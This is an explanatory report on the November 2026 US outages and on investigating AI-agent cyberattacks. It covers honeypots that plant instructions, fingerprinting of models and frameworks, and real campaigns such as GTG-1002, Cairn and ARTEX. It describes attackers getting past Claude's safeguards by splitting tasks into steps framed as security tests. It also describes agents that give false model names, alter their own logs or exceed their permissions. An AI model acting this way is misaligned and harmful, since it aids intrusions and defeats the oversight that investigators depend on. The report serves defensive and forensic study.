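On Monday evening Mullin told Fox News that he was 98% certain the country was not seeing a cyberattack. He gave three reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026): nobody had claimed responsibility, officials saw no suspicious traffic, and they saw no traces of intruders going in or out. The number was probably a figure of speech. Taken literally, it left a 2% chance of an attack, ten times the probability in the earlier example of a country with frequent outages where nobody had yet examined a machine.

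In that interview Mullin also repeated a theory from a contact in the technology industry that AI was to blame, though he did not claim to have checked it. Programs that write code had supposedly been repairing themselves, and each repair had forced further changes in older systems that could not keep up. That would be faulty maintenance rather than an attack. The theory also didn't fit the first failure of the week. Reguerra reported in *Microsoft confirms global outage resolved, rules out cyberattack* that Microsoft had said on 13 November that its outage was "not related to cyber or AI/agents".

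On Tuesday Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said urgent software repairs had caused the NSA's trouble. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, speaking in Manila, where it was already Wednesday, said the failures were completely unrelated and that there was "zero evidence" of "nefarious actors" behind them. The White House then made this the administration's formal position in *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026), released on 18 November.

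Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee the same day that, based on "what we know today", the failures were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said there was no indication of any malicious cyber activity, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. Mullin repeated his 98% figure but now applied it only to hacking by "our adversaries", according to KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration*.

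### The rush to repair PHP

Clayton's explanation for the NSA outage does not fit easily with Rubio's claim that the failures were completely unrelated. If organisations everywhere are making the same urgent repair, some of their systems will fail in the same weeks without anyone coordinating the failures.

The repair was to PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites. On 21 October security advisories warned of two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz and at OpenAI had used AI to help find them, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, admitted that people had known of the flaws since at least 2024 but had not agreed on a fix, because each proposal had drawbacks.

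AI's main contribution was to show that the flaws were dangerous. According to KIOS's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program affecting 70% of websites* (2026), Wiz said that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that AI models had made this much easier. The head of Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, said it saw tens of thousands of hacking attempts in the first 45 minutes after the flaws became public and millions by the next day.

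Some organisations shut their sites down on purpose. British and Finnish authorities took dozens of government services offline, and Japan's prime minister recommended suspending websites that their owners could not repair promptly. Other outages were accidental. Engineers usually have to restart a system to install a repair. According to Khaleej Times, Clayton told Fox Business that some systems were "not coming back as expected" and that handovers between systems were also failing.

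It is less clear how much of the week this explains. The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told the trade publication Nextgov that most of the outages appeared to be linked to efforts to patch flaws quickly with AI. The Washington Sun reported that the NSA and Wall Street executives had privately given members of Congress a similar explanation, involving flaws that AI had found, but Reuters could not verify this.

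The detailed accounts give causes other than patching for the two largest failures. Microsoft's defect dated from July, three months before the PHP announcement. The FAA's failure came from a long-planned equipment upgrade, though the contractor first tried to install the Arkansas router on 21 October, coincidentally the day of the PHP advisories. Patching therefore explains the NSA outage, according to Clayton, and might explain those at Apple, JPMorgan and United, whose short statements neither confirm nor exclude it.

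Hurried patching raises the rate of ordinary failures, so the cluster is less alarming if such patching caused even some of the outages. Organisations were still under pressure to patch quickly on 17 November, when CISA urged them to immediately fix a serious flaw in Java, another widely used programming language. Researchers said they had found the flaw with AI tools.

### How one router stopped the country's flights

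The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave Congress the first detailed account of the ground stop on 1 December. The contractor L3Harris owns and runs the network that carries radar and radio signals between air traffic control sites, and it is replacing copper lines with fibre-optic ones. The new routers act as translators between older parts of the network and newer digital equipment. According to Bedford, the failure developed in five steps:

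1. On 21 October an L3Harris technician tried to install a new router at a remote site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He failed and suspended the work.
2. He returned on 13 November. The main fibre line had a fault that he did not know about, and it prevented the router from configuring itself properly.
3. He forced the installation through.
4. The router set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The FAA had earlier put the flood at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds.
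5. The flood overwhelmed older routers elsewhere. Radar and communications became intermittent at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights, on backup lines as well as primary ones.

Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). An FAA employee helped trace the problem to El Dorado hours after it began. Cisco, which made the overwhelmed routers, found in a review that L3Harris had prolonged the instability by being slow to detect it, according to *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times.

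A second router, in Amarillo, Texas, began broadcasting data into the network at the same time as the one in Arkansas, although L3Harris had upgraded it weeks earlier. This looked suspicious at first, because simultaneous faults in two distant devices could suggest a remote attacker. Cisco's review found another possible explanation: L3Harris had switched on a broadcasting feature in routers at unsuitable places in the network. If the Texas router had the same setting, a disturbance in Arkansas might have set it off. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reported that the FAA switched off the suspect function on about 60 other routers as a precaution.

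The parties disagree about whose fault it was. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on 2 December that L3Harris had misconfigured the router and monitored the network badly. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Cisco says the two work together if integrated properly, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the maker of the new router, says its device did what the contractor had configured it to do.

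They also disagree about the logs, the network's records of what happened. Duffy said L3Harris would not hand them over and that he could not get them "because they own it". L3Harris replied that it had given full access and that FAA officials began reading the logs at its headquarters on 14 November, according to KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed*. Both could be true if officials could read the logs there but not copy them. Bedford also said the FAA had been unable to interview the technician.

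Duffy then asked his department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, to investigate L3Harris. In his memo, he mentioned possible misrepresentations about testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). He also asked for an audit of the FAA's supervision of the company. L3Harris welcomed the investigation.

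The dispute over the logs matters beyond the contract because logs are the best place to look for an intruder. If Duffy is right, his department did not have a full set when it told the public that it saw no sign of a hack. However, none of the companies has blamed a hacker, although each is under pressure to explain the failure and some might have preferred to blame a foreign attacker rather than their own mistake. There is also a precedent from November 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted flights across the country. The FAA later found that a system meant to warn of overloaded routers had failed.

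### Would the evidence also exclude an AI agent?

Officials were answering a question about hackers and hostile states. *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026), an article from The Rio Times' automated newsroom, reports that Rubio declined to speculate on whether AI had played a part. The officials did not publicly explain how their evidence applied to an AI agent that nobody had told to attack, so the reasoning here is the inference of this report's author.

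The lack of a claim of responsibility does not help rule out an attack by an AI system. An agent that breaks into a system while pursuing some other task has no reason to announce it. This evidence is weak even against human attackers, because spies rarely claim their work. The absence of chatter does not help either, because intelligence agencies overhear people making plans, and nobody would have planned an attack that an agent carried out without instructions.

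The absence of suspicious traffic is more useful. An agent that enters from outside has to send commands across the network, as a human intruder does, and may leave similar traces. But finding no traces is reassuring only if the search would have detected them. The SolarWinds intruders stayed hidden for months, and these assurances came within days. CISA, which would do much of the searching, had lost staff in the previous year's cuts and had no Senate-confirmed director.

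Traffic from outside would also reveal little about an agent that was already inside. Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its software, and the agent exceeds its permissions and disables a system. It would use a valid account on the company's own network, and its work would look like maintenance. At the hearing, Representative Dan Goldman pressed Clayton on whether the cause of the NSA outage was external or internal. Clayton answered that nothing pointed to "external threat actors". That answer would be true even if an agent of this kind had caused the outage, because the agent would be internal.

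A technical account can rule out an agent if it traces the causes of an outage back far enough, as Microsoft's does. Its engineers traced the outage to a particular change and shift of traffic, and the company ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. The FAA's account is nearly as good because it begins with a specific kind of mistake by a technician who was at the site, though the FAA still needs to hear from him.

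The other four explanations are incomplete. Apple's outage was attributed to "an internal update", but that doesn't identify who or what wrote, approved or installed the update. The same is true of JPMorgan's software bug, United's technology issue and the NSA's maintenance. None of this suggests that an AI agent was involved, and human error is much more likely. To rule out an agent, each organisation would have to check which user accounts made the changes and whether any of them belonged to an AI system.

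### Doubts in Congress

Members of both parties were unconvinced. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said that if the failures were a coincidence, they were "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Senator Rick Scott, also a Republican, said Americans felt they weren't hearing the whole story, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, thought it was too early to judge because the congressional leaders who receive classified briefings had not yet had one, according to The Rio Times.

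Hawley's instinct is understandable, but he treated the failures as equally large and entirely independent. Several were minor, and hurried patching may have made some of them more likely. Clayton answered the critics better than President Trump, who had told reporters that "things like that happen". The Korea Times reported that Clayton conceded the timing raised questions and said the public was right to ask them.

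Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer made the most practical proposal: a "red team" of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation, with a report to Congress by 1 December. This could have guarded against the danger that investigators who find one plausible fault stop looking for other causes. It is unclear whether the administration took up the idea.

Other critics were more concerned about negligence than hackers. When Duffy conceded that the FAA had not supervised L3Harris closely enough, Senator Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, told him that contractors need supervision at every step. Representative Jesús García asked why the administration's request for money to modernise air traffic control had grown from $30 billion to $50 billion within days of the ground stop. Bedford said the decision was above his pay grade, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details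 causes behind November national ground stop*. The request gave the administration a reason to emphasise the role of old equipment, but the companies' accounts also describe a technical failure.

### How long earlier outages took to explain

Three earlier outages also led people to suspect an attack. In January 2023 the FAA's system for sending safety notices to pilots failed, and the agency halted departures nationwide. In July 2024 a faulty file from CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. In April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds.

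| Outage | Time until an explanation | What ruled out an attack |
|---|---|---|
| US flight notices, January 2023 | Eight days | The FAA found that contractors had deleted files by mistake |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Hours for the cause, 18 days for the full analysis | The company had sent the file itself, and withdrawing it spared machines that came online later |
| Iberian blackout, April 2025 | Seven weeks for the Spanish government's report | Grid records showed voltage rising out of control, and a separate search of operators' computer systems found no sign of an attack |

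CrowdStrike could answer quickly because it alone had made the change, held the records and could reverse it. Microsoft was in much the same position in November 2026 and published a preliminary report within four days. The ground stop, for which the FAA needed 18 days to produce a preliminary analysis, was more like the Iberian blackout, in which several companies ran connected equipment and had reasons to blame one another.

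The day after Spain's blackout, the grid operator said it had found no sign of an intrusion, but ministers kept the possibility open until their own report, and a judge began an inquiry into possible sabotage. The US government, by contrast, reached its conclusion about six failures in less than a week. It could justify some of that speed, because it did not have to explain all six completely to show that they were not one coordinated attack. Once the two largest had separate and well-supported technical causes, little was left that looked like an attack on the country.

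Of the six organisations, only Microsoft is known to have published a full incident report. In early December the FAA was still evaluating its preliminary analysis, the inspector general's inquiry had barely begun, and Cisco's review was known only through the press. Apple, JPMorgan, United and the NSA had issued only short statements by 18 November, and it is unclear whether any of them has published an investigation since. The NSA may never publish one, because the network that slowed down is classified.

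## Telling an autonomous agent from a human hacker or a script

Nobody has publicly identified an intruder in the November outages. When investigators find signs of a break-in, they have to work out whether a person typed the commands, a script ran a fixed list, or an AI agent chose them as it went. If it was an agent, the quickest remedy may be to call its operator.

Victims can seldom tell from their own records whether an attack was carried out by an autonomous agent, a human hacker or a script. Decoy systems provide better evidence, but mostly about the software that carried out the attack, and rarely about who was running it or what that person had asked it to do.

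### What victims, operators and model providers can see

The victim of an intrusion sees the requests that reached its servers, their timing, the commands the intruder ran and the files the intruder left behind. An agent's operator can see far more, including the prompts (instructions) given to the agent, the reasoning the model wrote before each step and every use of a tool, often against several victims. A company that runs the model for the operator can see part of this too. Anthropic, for example, could describe how hackers used its Claude model in the GTG-1002 campaign of 2025 because their prompts had passed through its systems.

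According to SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program*, investigators of an ordinary incident collect system logs, network traffic and user activity. If an agent was involved, they also need its prompts, a list of its tools, a log of its decisions, records of who gave it authority and where its output went, and a snapshot of its settings. When the agent belongs to someone else, the victim has almost none of these additional records.

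Attackers occasionally reveal by mistake which AI agent they used. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified both the attacker's model, DeepSeek, and the software that ran it, Hermes Agent. The attacker had accidentally exposed the agent's session logs and configuration files.

An agent may attack because it obeyed commands hidden in a web page, so even a full set of the operator's prompts would not always show whether someone instructed the attack. Investigators also need a copy of everything the agent read, and the page may have changed since.

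### Speed, improvisation and style

Speed is the most obvious clue, but it shows only that an attack was automated, as in the freezer attacks. Slowness is even weaker evidence, because an operator can tell an agent to pause between steps, and some models write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

A change of plan after a failure is better evidence of an autonomous agent, because a simple script cannot adapt. It does not rule out a human hacker, who can also read an error message and try something else.

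Speed and improvisation are more informative together than separately. In one of Pasquini and colleagues' tests, a server refused an empty connection request and listed what the request had to contain. Two seconds later, the agent sent a complete request. Hardly anyone could read the message and write the answer that fast. A script could have sent the right answer only if its author had known the server's requirements in advance, and the researchers had made one of them up.

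This shows that a model handled one step of an attack. A person may still have chosen the target, and may have been watching, ready to step in when the agent got stuck, but the victim would not see either of these things.

Model-written text or code shows that someone used a model at some point, possibly weeks before the attack, but not that an autonomous agent carried out the attack. A program full of tidy explanatory comments, or a ransom note in the even prose of a chatbot, suggests that a model wrote it. But a human hacker may have asked a chatbot for the text, or copied code that another programmer had produced with AI.

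### Decoys that only an agent would answer

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what intruders do. Since no honest user has a reason to log in, nearly all its visitors are hostile or at least uninvited. In 2024 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, began adding messages that only a reader of English would act on. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes the design.

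Researchers set up a fake remote-login service on ten internet addresses in several countries and gave it names that sounded like government defence systems. They planted instructions in the welcome message, in the output of common commands and in files. One instruction told the visitor to run an odd command that included the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would ignore this or fail, while a language model could easily comply. If a visitor complied, the researchers used a second message to try to get it to reveal its original instructions.

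People can follow planted instructions too, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test to exclude humans. Their own trial agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds. Timing alone could not identify the agents, because most ordinary bots in the wild also replied in less than 1.7 seconds. The planted instructions were meant to exclude these scripts.

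In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and found eight potential AI agents. The researchers describe two of these. The first obeyed a planted instruction and typically replied in 1.7 seconds, but did not reveal its original instructions. The second also obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, and the researchers thought it was probably a person playing along.

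The eight detections are therefore only possible cases of AI agents. They amount to about one in a million attempts, so a false alarm rate of one in a million could account for all of them. The count is also old and covers only attackers who scan the internet for exposed login services, so it does not measure how often agents attack carefully chosen targets or how common they are in late 2026.

Researchers have since built decoys for other settings. *InferD* (2026) adapts Palisade's planted messages to a decoy that imitates a server running AI models, to study attacks on AI infrastructure. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) tested a decoy water-pumping system against 2,400 attacking agents, in four groups of 600 whose operators tried progressively harder to hide them. All the agents used the same freely downloadable model, altered so that it would not refuse harmful requests. Using a single model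 made the groups easier to compare, but the experiment cannot show whether the decoy would work as well against other models.

A decoy also has to convince attackers that it is real. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on honeypots and language models, separates attackers into simple bots, autonomous agents and skilled humans. It argues that cheap, static decoys are enough for bots, while agents need believable, consistent ones and skilled humans probably need something close to a real system. If so, a set of decoys may attract many agents and few skilled humans because of how its owner built it, and the count of each would be poor evidence of who is attacking real organisations.

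Agents are also getting better at spotting decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which the attack agent Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, compared with 19% when it did not.

Their own experiment shows that planted instructions have become less effective. In 30 runs, agents using five recent models attacked a decoy containing a planted message that asked for the model's name. None gave the true name, and all recognised the message as attempted manipulation. In 12 of 21 runs, the agent then called the machine a trap. The researchers excluded the other nine runs from this count because the agents had already read the name of the lab's machine, which contained the word "trap".

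The planted messages still had some use, because the agents sent blank or made-up answers to the address in the message 27 times. A visitor that sends such an answer has almost certainly read and understood the text, but one that ignores the message may be a script, a cautious person or an agent that recognized the trap.

The same researchers had much more success when they made the question part of the service. The server accepted connections only from clients that stated their model in a field that looked like an ordinary technical requirement. The agent gave its true model name in 14 of 15 attacks by the same five models, and no agent treated the field as hostile during the attack.

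### Recognising the model or the software around it

Once investigators know that an agent was responsible, they may be able to work out which model it used and therefore which company to ask for records. They may also be able to identify the agent framework, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded how AI agents and other visitors to a test website opened connections, moved the mouse and timed their requests. From these records, a classifier distinguished six kinds of agent from one another, from human visitors and from older web crawlers with 100% accuracy. Three of the six kinds ran on the same model, so the classifier must have been picking up differences in the surrounding software, which are easily mistaken for differences between models. The perfect score also required data from the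 whole visit. After three requests, the classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was just over 60%.

*Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen models using the same framework. The models searched Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon while a tracker recorded their clicks, scrolling and pauses. Recognition scores ranged from 45.4% for the hardest model to recognise on one set of tasks to 96.1% for the easiest on another. Guessing would have scored about 7%.

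But when the researchers tested their classifier on a different framework, it did little better than guessing. Training it on both frameworks brought the score back to between 74% and 81%. Random pauses between actions also lowered its accuracy until the researchers retrained it on visits with such pauses. It was poor at detecting models it had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it mostly scored above 0.6, but for one model that was very easy to recognise when known, it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks.

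An investigator faces all these problems at once, because they don't know which framework the attacker used or whether the model is on the list of candidates. A high score on a fixed list can therefore be misleading. According to Pasquini and colleagues, *Trace* used the commands that agents ran on a decoy to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions. The tests covered seven models, one from each family, and a single attack scenario.

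Pasquini and colleagues' own main test was harder. It covered 15 models and seven kinds of attack, from searching for weak points to stealing data, and they checked their method on tasks and frameworks left out of the training. Two of their decoys prompted each agent for its model's name and then required it to write short texts, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change, before it could collect what looked like passwords and keys.

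The names were often false. Many agents gave the name of a retired model, and one that ran on xAI's Grok 4.6 gave 41 different names in a single attack, the right one only once. The researchers discarded the names that agents commonly borrow and took the first plausible name that remained, which correctly identified the model in 88% of attacks on one decoy and 90% on the other. When they compared only the writing with samples from each model, they were right in 45% and 54%. When they used the name where there was a plausible one, and the writing otherwise, they were right in 91% and 92%.

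Nearly all of that accuracy depends on agents giving their real model names, and an attacker can instruct them to give false ones. When the researchers did this in a further test with six models, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying models from their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers suggest trusting a stated name only if it belongs to a model whose writing they have on file, which restored overall accuracy to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models that were not on file. An attacker could defeat the rule by telling the agent to name a model that was.

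The framework may be harder to disguise because the model does not control it. A fourth decoy leaked passwords in three formats. Some frameworks hide part of a password before the model reads it, so an agent that tried to log in with a shortened password revealed which framework it was using. The decoy also held requests for 150 seconds to see when the agent's software timed out. It identified the correct framework, out of four, in 92% of attacks. Half of the errors came from visits too short to provide enough data.

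These figures come from laboratory tests. The makers' safeguards kept most of the strongest commercial models out of the tests, although the researchers got special access to Claude Opus 5. A small trial on the open internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one by an agent that gave its model as DeepSeek-V4.1, which was not among the 15 models tested in the laboratory. There is usually no way to check such a claim when it comes from a real attacker.

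Thousands of people may use the same model through the same free framework, so correctly identifying the AI agent does not identify the attacker. If one company runs the model, it can search its logs for the customer who contacted the victim's server at the time of the attack. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no such logs, and investigators have to fall back on tracing servers and payments.

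### Why the evidence is hard to preserve

In November 2026 NIST published a report on a workshop it held on 14 May with more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. According to ExecutiveGov, participants were concerned that an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, so investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident. An analyst can run a copy of an ordinary malicious program in isolation and watch it do the same thing again. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, and one different word early on can lead an agent to take different actions. The model's provider may also have updated it since the incident.

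Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warned, in a summary of his workshop talk published by NIST (2026), that forensic work will "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". This would mean saving the exact version of the model, its settings, its prompts and the replies from its tools while the agent is running. The agent might still not repeat the same act, but investigators could run it many times and see how often it did something similar, which would help them judge whether the act was rare or typical.

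Records can also disappear. In October the US agencies recommended that developers run agents on single-use machines where possible, which limits the damage an agent can do. But deleting such a machine also deletes its logs, unless the operator has copied them elsewhere. The agencies also ask operators to preserve the model and its environment as far as an investigation requires, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Other records survive but are unreliable, because an agent with access to its own logs can change them, as agents did in the Hugging Face case.

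The remaining pieces are often spread among several firms. One company may supply the model, another resell it, a third rent out the machine and a fourth run the service the agent used as a tool. Workshop participants wanted contracts that give customers the right to audit their suppliers, early notice of incidents and a commitment to provide evidence. Such contracts would help an organisation whose own agent had misbehaved, but an outside victim has no contract with any of these companies and would have to rely on their goodwill, a court or the police.

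MeriTalk reports that participants saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The prompts of an agent that handles medical appointments, for instance, contain patients' details. NIST plans to review how its guidance on logging should change and to work on common ways of tracing what agents do, but it has set no deadlines.

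### Identifiers and tamper-resistant logs

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if each agent had its own identity. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) listed "agent identities" among the agency's projects in January, and participants in the May workshop asked for tighter control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use. The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar recommends giving every agent its own credential. An organisation that did so could check whether an AI system had made a faulty change, a question that Apple, JPMorgan, United and the NSA left open in November.

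An agent could also identify itself to other organisations' websites by signing each request with a secret key. The website would check the signature against a public register that named the operator, so a victim would know whom to call. Nobody could forge the signature without stealing the key.

Logs can have similar protection if each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the operator also has to keep copies on a machine that the agent cannot reach. The Mitiga executive likewise recommends keeping logs out of the agent's reach, and says investigators should check the agent's own account of events. Even a log protected this way can contain false entries that the agent supplied, because the protection only shows whether an entry has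 changed since the system wrote it.

A hostile operator will not register an agent or keep honest logs. Websites could turn away unsigned visitors, but this would also shut out many ordinary people and would not stop an intruder who gets in through a flaw. Established companies may not cooperate fully either. Kang and colleagues cite Cloudflare's observation that Perplexity, an AI search company, had disguised its software as ordinary visitors to get around websites' restrictions.

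The objection is decisive for attacks directed by humans, but much weaker for attacks an agent carries out uninstructed. The developers that disclosed such incidents in 2026 had no reason beforehand to hide their agents from victims. A signature on the agents' traffic could have shortened the search for the operator to minutes. The signature would fail to identify the operator if an agent stole someone else's credentials or moved to a machine that did not add it, but unsigned requests would be no harder to trace than they are now.

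The table sets out what each kind of evidence can contribute on its own.

| Evidence | Machine | Operator | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very fast actions | Automation, but either a script or an agent | Nothing | Nothing |
| A sensible new step within seconds of an unforeseen obstacle | Probably an agent, at least for that step | Nothing | What the intruder was trying to reach |
| Text in a model's style | Someone used a model, perhaps only to write the text | Very little | Only what the text itself states, which may be false |
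| A fast, fitting reply to an instruction planted in a decoy | Very probably an agent | Nothing, unless the agent reveals its prompt | Usually nothing |
| A stated model name or a recognised writing style | The probable model, if the agent is truthful or the model is already on file | Which provider to ask, if one runs the model | Nothing |
| Behaviour typical of a framework | The probable framework | Very little, since many people use the same one | Nothing |
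| A valid agent signature | A registered agent, or someone with its stolen key | The registered operator | Nothing |
| The model provider's logs | Which model acted and what it produced | The customer's account, which may be stolen or in a false name | What the customer asked for |
| The operator's full record, with everything the agent read | Which steps the agent chose | Who gave the agent its task | Whether anyone instructed the attack, if the record is complete and unaltered |

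## Attacks that people ran through AI agents, and the search for who was behind them

Victims of an AI attack rarely see the prompts and logs that would explain it. In several attacks in 2026, investigators could read them because the attackers had left them publicly accessible on the internet. These records show in unusual detail what people told their agents to do, but contain much less about whom those people worked for. Security companies linked many of the attacks to China, with varying confidence. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have formally blamed anyone for any of them.

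### GTG-1002: the first widely known case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. A ten-day investigation found an espionage campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025). Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002.

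The hackers chose the targets and stepped in a handful of times during each intrusion. Claude scanned networks, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The hackers got past its safeguards by splitting the work into small steps and presenting it as a security test. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords it had made up.

Anthropic said that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, but this figure doesn't measure its share of the important decisions. Choosing a ministry as a target is one decision, while scanning its network takes thousands of actions, which an ordinary scanning program can also do. Anthropic also corrected its account of the attack's speed, from thousands of requests a second to thousands of requests, often several a second.

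Anthropic assessed "with high confidence" that the Chinese government was behind the campaign. No independent agency had confirmed this when Fox Business published *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "unfounded speculation". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's openness but asked how it had discovered the attack and how it knew that China backed the attackers. Security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators that other organisations could search for.

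Anthropic could see what its customer had asked for, but it needed other evidence to know that the customer worked for a government, and it did not publish any.

### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

While tracking hackers, the Israeli security company Dream found an online archive of 1,395 files that held the evidence for the Taiwan attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*, the agents mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 user accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records over four days in early July 2026.

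The operators had built their system from two free agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, neither designed for hacking. The system ranked the possible ways to break in and changed the ranking as it gathered more information. When one technique failed, another agent searched the internet for an alternative. Dream could not tell which model the agents used.

Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, told SC Media he would call the attack "near-autonomous". People had selected the targets, set the objectives, assembled the framework and apparently persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised test. He also pointed out that the weaknesses were familiar. The agents obtained employees' names and login identifiers from a system that required no password, and guessed passwords based on them.

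The operators wrote to one another in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Dream saw a "high probability" of a connection to China but blamed no specific group or country, and it would not name the victim. The stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. A person who knew of the incident told the Financial Times that the target was Taiwan.

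Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs at first declined to comment. SC Media reported that the ministry then confirmed an AI-assisted attack but did not say which country was responsible. The confirmation makes it much more likely that Dream's archive was genuine, but it adds nothing to the evidence against China.

The choice of framework does not identify the attacker. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* (2026) reports that in late July the security company Palo Alto Networks described a different Chinese-speaking individual who was using the same framework to look for vulnerable systems.

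### One hacker, 1,200 websites and $5,000

In October 2026 Reuters reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found him through Cairn, a publicly available platform for coordinating AI agents. The hacker had left his copy of Cairn exposed to the internet, so Fagerland could watch the attacks as they happened, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which retells the Reuters story.

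On 25 September, the hacker began directing his agents at online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites. At one large company they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched records for connected systems and found a public control panel. After hours of testing, they were able to run their own commands.

Fagerland did not name the victims. Reuters identified some of them from the activity on Cairn, including the tractor maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The damage seems to have been modest in these cases. Deere said it had found no sign of access to sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a secondary page with product manuals. Cummins was investigating an attack on a contractor's site.

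Fagerland estimated that the campaign, which used DeepSeek's models and Claude Code, cost about $5,000 in computing, or about $4 for each site the agents tried and $50 for each company they broke into. He considered the hacker's methods amateurish.

A campaign against more than a thousand organisations in four countries used to suggest a large team, and therefore a state or a well-organised gang. One person with $5,000 can now run such a campaign, so its scale is weaker evidence of who was behind it. The available account gives no sign that this hacker worked for a government, and no government seems to have accused another of involvement.

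Cairn's developer, who uses the name le1xia0, said he built the platform to solve problems and did not intend it for harmful use. Other hackers were using it too. Fagerland saw one steal a large amount of credit-card data and another try to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

### Google's self-running exploit system

In November 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a system that it called "exploit_agent", which ran on a server and attacked French media, entertainment and education websites. According to The Free Press Journal, it worked in four steps:

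1. It compared a program's code before and after its maker released a security update.
2. It worked out from the changes which flaw the update repaired.
3. It wrote code to exploit the flaw.
4. It used that code against sites that had not yet installed the update.

Several agents shared the work, some using commercial models and others using models the operator ran locally. Google described this as the first fully autonomous AI-powered cyberattack, with no person involved between the release of an update and the attack. Somebody still had to build and start the system, and the concentration on French sites in three sectors suggests that somebody also chose the targets.

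The claim is a change for Google. At the start of November, one of its researchers, Rohit Nambiar, had said there was no evidence yet of hacking with no human in the loop, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. The new case may have changed the company's view, or the two statements may rely on different definitions of "in the loop".

The main clue to the operator was a set of comments in Russian. They support describing the group as Russian-speaking but do not connect it to the Russian government.

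### ARTEX: one tool, many attackers

ARTEX has appeared in more of these cases than any other tool. A Chinese developer known as Autumn-27 released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026, for authorised penetration testing. The Chinese security company ThreatBook later said that one of its product managers had started ARTEX as a personal project, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*.

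An ARTEX user types a goal in ordinary language. A main agent passes it to planning agents, which divide it into tasks for worker agents, and all of them record what they learn in a shared file. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as DeepSeek, Claude or GPT. The user can add instructions while the agents work or leave them alone.

After reports of abuse, Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks. By then many people had copies. In early November researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet, and the FBI believed the true number of installations was higher.

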